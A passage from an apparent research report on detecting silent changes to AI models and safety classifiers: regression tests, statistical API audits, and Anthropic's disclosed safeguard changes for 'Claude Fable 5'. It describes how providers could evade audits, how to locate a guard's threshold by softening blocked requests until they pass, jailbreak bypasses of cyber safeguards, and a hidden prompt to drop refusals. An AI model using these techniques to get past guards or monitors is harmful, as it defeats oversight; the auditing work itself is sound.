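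They also suggest saving money by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. Dropping those whose result never changed in ten runs of the original model nearly halved a set of 12,032 questions, and the shorter set still caught 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in one compressed model. This seems a bad choice for a safety test, because the 356 missed flips were all on questions where the original model had been consistent, and an auditor would most want to know when a guard stops blocking a request it has always blocked.

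### Regression tests for a toxicity classifier

In 2023, Ma and colleagues applied regression testing to a safety task. The models they tested are long obsolete, so the figures are only of historical interest, but the study still bears unusually directly on silent drift. They asked five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family to label 1,000 news comments and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. They tried four prompts and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update.

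Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised a prompt's overall accuracy, it also broke at least one formerly correct prediction. Nearly two thirds of the regressions occurred where the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so they were not limited to borderline cases.

One of the updates happened silently behind the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo`. On the news comments, it lowered the simplest prompt's accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% but raised the accuracy of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. Two developers using the alias for the same task with different prompts could therefore have seen opposite effects.

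Accuracy was a weak measure for the news comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the more balanced GitHub set but 90% of its regressions, so the updates mostly caused the classifier to miss toxicity it had previously caught.

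Ma and colleagues argue that giving each case its own pass-or-fail test is impractical when one prediction in ten regresses, and that an overall average is too coarse. They recommend testing slices, groups of related cases such as toxic remarks about politics, and raising an alarm when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount. This method would catch the drop in self-harm accuracy in the worked example. It could still miss one catastrophic failure in a large slice, so a safety test should also include a short list of cases the classifier must never get wrong.

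### Training a new version to keep old successes

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips, and most of the basic methods date from before 2025. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises them as training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, or keeping the old model running and choosing between the two answers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposed blending the weights of the old and new models, which needs less compute.

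*MUSCLE* (2024) trained a small add-on for language models to make an update more compatible with the previous version. In one test, it cut negative flips in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 from 10.3% of cases to 6.1%. It did not help with an update of Microsoft's Phi model that brought a larger gain in accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extended the idea to attacks, since a new version can misclassify a manipulated input that the old one classified correctly. An updated guard classifier could likewise miss jailbreaks that the previous version caught.

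*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses negative flips that occur when an image classifier gains new categories. Adding categories can shrink the margin by which the correct label outscores the others, so a slight shift in the boundary between categories is enough to flip the result. The method tries to preserve those margins.

Sheng and Lu tested keeping the old model alongside the new one. They used signals such as the new model's confidence to pick out the 10% of requests most likely to have regressed, and sent those to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, for only one of the three updates they tried. The old model gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right, so sending requests back can introduce as many errors as it fixes. No single signal predicted the regressions well across tasks and updates.

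All these methods suit guards better than scoring classifiers. Even if a method prevented all 300 negative flips in the worked example, the 500 repairs would still change labels, so new results would not be comparable with old ones. Updates to Perspective caused the same problem.

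## Detecting a hidden change from outside: statistical tests on API outputs

A regression test works when the tester can run both versions, but an outsider who suspects a silent update has only old answers and a service that may have changed since. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this situation, most of them since 2024. The most sensitive can detect a tiny change to a language model for a few dollars a year, but hardly any of these tests would detect a change to a guard classifier.

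### Telling a change from chance

Even an unchanged chatbot varies its answers, so a test has to determine whether two batches of answers differ more than two batches from a single model would.

Many of the methods use a permutation test. The tester pools the old and new answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and measures how much the groups differ. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the groups differ by chance alone. If only eight shuffles give a difference at least as large as the one between the old and new answers, the p-value is 0.008, and a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the service had changed. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

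Frequent monitoring multiplies false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 a year on a service that never changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a method called testing by betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new batch of outputs that the model has changed, at odds that give no advantage if it hasn't. If the model hasn't changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, no matter how many bets they place, so the tester raises the alarm at $20.

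### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares text from a service with text from a reference. The reference can be an open model that the tester runs, or the same service at an earlier date.

In their main test, they ask for a continuation of 25 Wikipedia passages and collect about ten answers per passage from each source. For every pair of answers to the same passage, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then compute

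difference = average match within batch A + average match within batch B − 2 × average match across the batches.

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at 9. To measure the difference between the sources, add the average for each source and subtract twice the average across sources, which gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. A permutation test checks whether 6 is more than chance would produce.

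At the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the team had quantized or watermarked (altered to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code. Most of these methods work because a change made for one purpose usually affects unrelated answers too.

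In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one company's access point for one of four Llama models. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers varied less than the original model's, so a different decoding setting might explain the gap. These results are too old to be strong evidence of what the same companies serve today.

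Other researchers have simplified the comparison. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary to tell several old OpenAI models apart. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models strongly favour certain options, so 250 answers to five such questions give a usable fingerprint. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the method works on proprietary models such as GPT-6 Luna.

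Miao and colleagues designed their test to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, so it compares the reseller's endpoint with a trusted one, such as the developer's own. If the developer changes the model, a reference collected afterward will reflect the change too. To detect drift, one would have to compare the service with a fingerprint stored earlier.

### Log-probability tracking

Some services return log probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next tokens, and they contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

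Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and request one token of output. They repeat the request to average out small fluctuations in the log probabilities, then compare each token's average between two dates. The test statistic is the mean absolute change. If one token's average goes from −1.20 to −1.35 and another's from −2.10 to −2.00, the statistic is (0.15 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.125. A permutation test then estimates how likely a change at least this large would be if the model had stayed the same.

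To measure sensitivity, the team built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five open models. The alterations include up to 512 steps of fine-tuning, random noise in the weights and deleted weights, and they range from barely perceptible to drastic. AUC here measures how well each test separates altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
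|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It was less able to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources and changes the weights much less. Many of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than those Gao and colleagues tested, so the low score for model equality testing doesn't contradict their results.

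The main obstacle is access. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned log probabilities.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, presents a method that needs only the API's text output. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), searches for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token of the answer.

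A short calculation shows why such prompts are so sensitive. A model gives each token a score called a logit. If the two leading tokens' logits differ by *g*, and no other token has a realistic chance, the model picks the leader with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update raises the leader's logit by 0.05.

| Gap before the update | Temperature | Leader's probability before | Leader's probability after |
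|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 51.2% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need about 25,000 answers from each date to have a good chance of detecting the shift from 50% to 51.2%. At a very low temperature, the same update almost eliminates one of two previously tied answers, so a few requests are enough to detect it. Without a tie, lowering the temperature hides the update. The study proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied prompts and shrinks to zero for all others.

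Exact ties between the most likely tokens should be extremely rare, but rounding makes many near-ties behave like ties. To find prompts that trigger them, called border inputs, the tester sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Trying up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint turned up at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The tester then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

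A single check on one prompt is weak evidence of a change, because if two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time. Using five prompts and requiring the change to persist make false alarms less likely. On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a variant of model equality testing, reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

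### Allowing for honest differences in serving

A test that flags any change will also flag changes that an auditor may consider harmless. For example, companies that serve the same open model choose different software, temperatures and system prompts. Two methods try to detect a different model while limiting these false alarms, and both require a copy of the claimed model that the tester can run.

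*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether an API is serving the same model as a local copy. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the auditor requests one answer from the API and generates 100 with the local model. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its words tend to be, then ranks the API's answer among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. Ranks that bunch together indicate a different model.

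Researchers simulated services that sent some share of requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when a hidden system prompt encouraged the model to ignore its safety training. It was 0.39 to 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8 bits, where false alarms alone would give about 0.05. The hidden-prompt result matters most for safety because it shows that an instruction to drop refusals can also alter answers to ordinary questions.

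The study also found a harmless difference. Model equality testing rejected one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. Once the team restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses legitimate variation in a service's answers. A different temperature or repetition penalty shifts all of the answers slightly. If the service instead sends some requests to a substitute model, a few answers will look very unlike the claimed model's, while the rest look normal.

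The method uses surprisal, which is high when the claimed model considers a token improbable. For each answer, the tester computes

*z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation.

The tester next finds the temperature at which the *z* values of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes the common shift. The tester then counts the answers with *z* above 3. To set the limit for this count, the tester runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the most permissive result. In the main experiments, which used 200 requests, the limit was five to eight answers, and an endpoint failed if its count was higher.

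On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests, calibrated to tolerate the same configurations, detected none of the main substitutes at that rate. Tolerating legitimate differences evidently makes those tests much less powerful.

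API-TAIL did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. It detected one host's copy of that release in 33% of audits with short answers, and almost never detected another host's copy in audits with long answers. This is a serious weakness for detecting drift, since a silent update may well replace a model with a closely related one. Tests that tolerate legitimate changes also pose a risk when checking safety claims, because a new system prompt may be legitimate and still change what the service refuses.

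The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | What the tester needs | New requests per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text from the service and from a reference | About 250 |
| Choices from short lists | Text from the service and a stored fingerprint | 250 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities from the service | 10 in the benchmark |
| Border inputs (B3IT) | Text at temperature 0 or close to it | 15 |
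| Rank-based uniformity test | The model's weights and 10,000 local answers | 100 |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor | 200 |

### What monitoring has found

In the largest published monitoring effort, Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities by querying 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. They reported a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller changes.

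Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though a name such as `deepseek-r1-0528` refers to one published set of weights. The log probabilities changed once on Crusoe's endpoint for that model and three times on Fireworks' endpoint for `deepseek-chat-v3-0324`. The companies may have kept the weights and changed the software, hardware or numerical precision.

The team asked several companies about the suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

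The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change over a combined 6.9 years of observation. One of them was the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which the team followed from June to December 2025. This is better evidence about pinned snapshots than the eight scores of exactly zero described earlier, which another paper used to claim that the same snapshot had changed in mid-2026. Both findings could be correct, though, because the periods don't overlap.

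Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026, and found persistent changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The two rates are hard to compare because the second study selected cheap endpoints and used a different rule for counting changes.

Together AI's public changelog explains one of the eight. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. A customer who had tested the original model and did not read the changelog would have kept using the old name while receiving answers from the new one. The changelog entry is also evidence that the test works on real services, where researchers seldom learn whether an alarm was correct.

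Stability also varies between companies that serve the same model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers to embeddings and compares their distribution with a baseline. In November 2025, the monitor raised an alarm at nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the Kimi K2 model, but raised none for the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. A real update would be hard to detect on a service whose outputs change every few hours, because there is no stable baseline for comparison.

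In December 2025, the same monitor detected a change at another host, Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

### Services that recognise a test

These methods work best when the provider isn't trying to defeat them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could do so. The provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, send a random share of requests to a cheaper model, or stop returning log probabilities.

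When random mixing sent 20% of requests to a quantized model, model equality testing detected it no more often than it raised false alarms. Comparing answers word for word with a local copy's also failed, because even at temperature 0 the services' answers never exactly matched the local ones across 100 queries. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available at the time could reliably audit a determined adversary, and they see more promise in hardware that attests which model it is running.

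A provider can obstruct a test without intending to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests used for log-probability tracking. OpenAI's own API continued to accept these requests. Chauvin and colleagues recorded the hour of the change but do not give a reason for it.

Deliberate evasion is probably a smaller concern for silent updates than for resale fraud, since a developer that retrains its safety classifier usually has no reason to disguise the change. But even an honest developer may train the next version on a published set of test prompts, and the prompts can then lose their value as a test.

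### How far the tests reach guard classifiers

These tests examine the main model and whatever surrounds every request, such as the system prompt, so a clean result is almost no evidence about a guard classifier that acts only on harmful requests. No sensible guard would block the letter "x", so a company could switch off its guard entirely without changing the log probabilities for that prompt. Wikipedia passages, random numbers and most border inputs have the same limitation.

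The test by Richter and colleagues measures a safety behaviour. It sends the same prompts to an approved model and the current one, scores both sets of answers for toxicity, and applies a betting-based statistical test to the difference. The tester can set a tolerance so that small shifts don't count. The team fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time using up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed far fewer prompts for the more altered ones. False alarms stayed below 5%.

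An outsider running this test may no longer have access to the approved model and would then have to use stored answers in its place. The test also scores toxicity with Perspective API, so it will need a different classifier once that service closes.

Another approach is to send ordinary traffic and count how often the guard blocks a request. Suppose the block rate was 5% last month and may now be 4%. The standard formula for the number of requests needed in each period is

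*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.04, the result is

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 6,700.

So the tester needs about 6,700 requests in each month, and would still miss the change one time in five.

Some safeguards, including one on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, act on far fewer requests. If a safeguard acts on 0.03% of traffic, a tester needs about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, because the chance that *n* requests all miss it is 0.9997ⁿ. To distinguish a rate of 0.03% from 0.06%, the tester needs about 78,000 requests per period, according to the sample-size formula.

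The safeguard may also be hard to notice, because if it passes flagged requests to a fallback, the user may receive an answer that looks normal. API-TAIL is designed to detect this kind of partial substitution, but the rerouting is much too rare. A batch of 200 random requests would contain a rerouted one only about 6% of the time, and API-TAIL requires at least six atypical answers to raise an alarm.

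### A private set of borderline prompts

The solution is to choose prompts near the guard's threshold, much as B3IT chooses prompts near a tie. Suppose the guard's threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.45, and 1% of ordinary requests score between those values. The block rate rises from 4% to 5%, and detecting this with random traffic takes 6,700 requests in each period. If a tester instead uses 40 prompts whose scores are spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.60, ten of them lie between the old and new thresholds. The guard used to pass those ten and now blocks them, and no prompt changes in the other direction.

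McNemar's test from the previous section gives (10 − 0)² ÷ 10 = 10, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten changes would go the same way only about 0.2% of the time. In this invented case, 40 requests per period are enough to detect a change that would otherwise require 6,700.

Most guards don't return scores, so the tester has to find the threshold by trial and error. One way is to take a request that the guard blocks, soften it step by step until it passes, and keep the last few versions. The tester should then send these versions several more times to establish a baseline. Otherwise, a prompt that was blocked once by chance could later look like evidence of a change. When a service returns scores, as OpenAI's moderation service does, comparing the scores of fixed texts over time is simpler and more sensitive.

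The test prompts should stay private so that the provider cannot train on them or recognise them. Repeated requests about weapons or self-harm may still get an account suspended, and some providers' terms restrict this kind of testing.

Borderline prompts can't show how often the guard acts on real traffic because they are deliberately unrepresentative. They can also miss changes in how the guard handles other prompts. For example, a retrained guard might treat all 40 prompts as before but fail on a new type of jailbreak. A good private set would therefore cover every category of harm in the safety claim, and include clearly harmful requests that the guard should always block and harmless ones that it should always pass.

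### What an alarm leaves open

Together's replacement of one model with another and Parasail's move to new hardware both triggered alarms. A tester could not have distinguished the two causes from the outputs alone, and the explanations had to come from the companies, one in a changelog and the other in a direct reply. Likewise, if a classifier starts blocking ten prompts it used to allow, a tester can't tell from the outputs what kind of change caused it. The company's reason for the change is even harder to infer, since it might make the same change to stop an attack, satisfy a regulator or save money.

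The size of a statistical difference is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a set of programming problems, differences in the endpoints' text accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gaps between their accuracy scores. Nobody has shown that text differences predict differences in safety any better. One step of fine-tuning can set off the most sensitive tests without making any practical difference.

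Chauvin and colleagues suggest using cheap monitoring to decide when to run a more thorough evaluation. For a guard, that evaluation needs prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Without those labels, a tester who sees ten more prompts blocked cannot tell whether the guard is stopping more attacks or refusing more legitimate questions.

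## Changes and gaps that developers have disclosed

An outside test can show that a service has changed, but usually only the company can say what it changed and why. Companies sometimes publish that information to advertise an improvement or because something has gone wrong. One of the fullest records is for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards went through at least four configurations in two months without a change to the model's name.

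### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra guard classifiers. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists three areas that these classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests would fall back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic would tell the user each time. On average, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

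The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in its *System Card* (2026), a safety document of more than 300 pages. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original in full. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building software for large training runs. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and the user would not know. The possible methods Anthropic named were rewriting the prompt, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) and applying a small fine-tuned add-on.

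Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate for those organisations could have been much higher. Assuming they accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they sent 1%. A random sample of requests would hardly ever trigger such a safeguard, but a laboratory testing Fable 5 on AI engineering might have triggered it often.

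The safeguard was there from the first day and Anthropic had published the policy, so this was not a silent update. But responses did not show whether the safeguard had affected them. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development during those days may have collected a mixture of normal and weakened answers that they could not separate later, even with a complete log.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. With a hidden safeguard, Anthropic could target more narrowly, keep false positives low, and release the model sooner. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* similarly argues that attackers who work by trial and error need to know when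 a safeguard has stopped them.

However, honest users need the same information to report false alarms, and auditors need it to find a guard's threshold with borderline prompts, so a provider can't easily hide it from attackers alone. The essay also warns that a hidden safeguard could grow in scope without outsiders noticing. They might see that the model had become worse at some tasks, but they couldn't tell whether the safeguard was responsible.

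### The reversal and the edited system card

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers began to object within hours of the release. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* wrote that such a fallback happened while they were using Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. They said the work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

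The visible version was probably less precise, because a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. The estimate of 0.03% therefore applies only to the hidden version, and the rewritten passage in the system card gives no figure for the visible one. Anthropic said the change would begin "this week" and one part of the API support would follow a few days later, so tests run on 10 or 11 June may have reached either version.

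Anthropic also changed the system card. The changelog records that on 11 June the company replaced the description of the safeguard, removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version, and noted that a discussion of model welfare concerned that version. The cover is still dated 9 June, so two papers could cite the system card with the same date and accurately describe different safeguards.

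Anthropic edited the card again on 25 June, changing the alignment risk rating in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The published card had contained both ratings for 16 days. A careful reader can trace these edits through the changelog, but it does not reproduce the deleted text. The original wording of the safeguard policy is easy to check today largely because critics copied it.

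On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the same results and concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Fable 5, but it still trained a new classifier.

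### A stricter cyber classifier and a looser biology classifier

Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic, the new cyber classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gives no figure for that increase. The classifier used at launch had already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin.

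In August, Anthropic loosened a different safeguard, which at launch had blocked almost all biology questions, including many about everyday health. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. A test such as RefusalBench, which consists of protein-design requests, might therefore show little change.

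The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier acts, not how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it does not publish a miss rate. For example, if the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests to the fallback, ten of them harmful, and the new one sends 150, the reduction is 85% whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or only seven. In the first case the update removed 850 false alarms and nothing else, while in the second it also let three of the ten harmful requests through.

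The August post also mentions that flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. This follows the system card's rule that flagged requests in Anthropic's apps go to the most recent Opus model. The fallback therefore works like an alias. When Anthropic moves it to a new Opus, a different model answers flagged requests, even if neither Fable 5 nor its classifiers have changed.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Effect reported by Anthropic |
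|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with three visible safeguards and one hidden one | Visible fallbacks in under 5% of sessions; hidden safeguard affects about 0.03% of traffic |
| 11 June | Hidden safeguard replaced by a visible fallback | Possibly more false positives |
| 12 June | Both models withdrawn | No access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases; more false positives in coding |
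| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

Anthropic announced each of these steps, so the updates after launch were not silent, but they were unversioned. Developers request the model as `claude-fable-5`, and neither the July post nor the August post introduces a new identifier. Readers can still work out which safeguards applied to a test from its date, except around 11 June.

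### Results that describe only one configuration

Many figures in the system card depend on parts of the service that Anthropic later changed or may change at any time. Anthropic acknowledges this for one large group of safety tests, calling the Fable 5 results "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026".

| Published result for Fable 5 | What it depends on | What has changed or may change |
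|---|---|---|
| Fallback in under 5% of sessions | The visible classifiers at launch | Cyber classifier in July, biology classifier in August |
| 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes flagged | The launch cyber guard | Cyber classifier in July |
| 5% of short cyber tasks completed by an automated attacker | The launch cyber guard | Cyber classifier in July |
| 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The launch classifiers, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback | Cyber classifier in July, fallback model by August |
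| 96% appropriate responses in long conversations about self-harm | A near-final system prompt for the Claude app | System prompt, at any time |

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The 410 episodes appear to be runs of Mythos 5 without safeguards, with five attempts at each of 41 flaws under two sets of conditions. If so, Fable 5's guard would have noticed 407 of them. It took the guard 27 turns on average. Anthropic could run the July guard on the same episodes and look for negative flips, but the July announcement doesn't report such a comparison.

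The cyber guard has two stages. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the guard blocks the conversation. Retraining either stage or moving a threshold would produce a different guard, so the name "the cyber classifier" does not identify which version somebody tested.

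The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested what Anthropic calls the "final launch version" of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers found a way to get answers to individual harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get through several steps of a longer task, but could not reliably complete one. The institute described these results as interim and was still testing when Fable 5 came out.

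The public had access to that version for only three days. Fable 5 returned with a different cyber classifier, so neither the bypass nor the evidence of resistance necessarily applies to the later service. Old results are still useful because a weakness in one version may carry over to the next. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, had developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

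Some of the launch evidence for Fable 5 came from tests of another model, Opus 4.8. The announcement cites more than 1,000 hours of outside testing in a bug bounty, a contest that pays people to find faults. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. According to the system card, about 1,000 of those hours went into a public contest against Opus 4.8, which had the same language-model classifier as Fable 5 but a probe trained on its own activations. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, compared with about 100,000 in the public one. Anthropic notes the difference in the system card but not in the announcement.

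The Terminal-Bench score shows how a guard can affect a test of ordinary ability. In this benchmark, models carry out coding tasks on a computer's command line. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. If those trials had matched Opus 4.8's average and the others had matched Mythos 5's, Fable 5 would have scored

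0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Chance may account for part of the gap. The flagged tasks may also have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or changing models midway may have hurt performance. Since the July classifier flags more coding requests, the score may well have changed again, but the published figures don't show by how much.

Results also depend on how a tester reaches Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the Opus model automatically. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although developers can opt in to an automatic fallback. The same benchmark could therefore record an answer from Opus in the apps and a refusal through the API's default settings. The notice and the API response both show what happened, so testers can at least report how many of their results came from Fable 5 itself.

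The results on self-harm depend more on the system prompt than on the classifiers. Fable 5 responded appropriately in 58% of long test conversations through the API without a system prompt, and in 96% with the app's near-final prompt. The margins of error are wide (14 and 6 percentage points), but the difference is much larger. Mythos 5, which had no deployment safeguards in these tests, scored 54% without a system prompt, so the classifiers seem to have contributed little. A company that built its own product on the API could not rely on the 96% figure, and Anthropic could change it by editing the prompt.

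One safety conclusion also depends on which model is the fallback. Anthropic did not publish separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the guard consistently triggers on cyber tasks, so the model performs almost identically to Opus 4.8. Once flagged cyber requests go to Opus 5 instead, Fable 5 needs to be compared with Opus 5.

### Eleven months without a biology classifier

The changes to Fable 5 affected safeguards that were running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had no biology classifiers on its human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help improve them.

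The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap disclosed in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers that block bioweapon-related content in May 2025, but no traffic on its contractor platforms passed through a classifier until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

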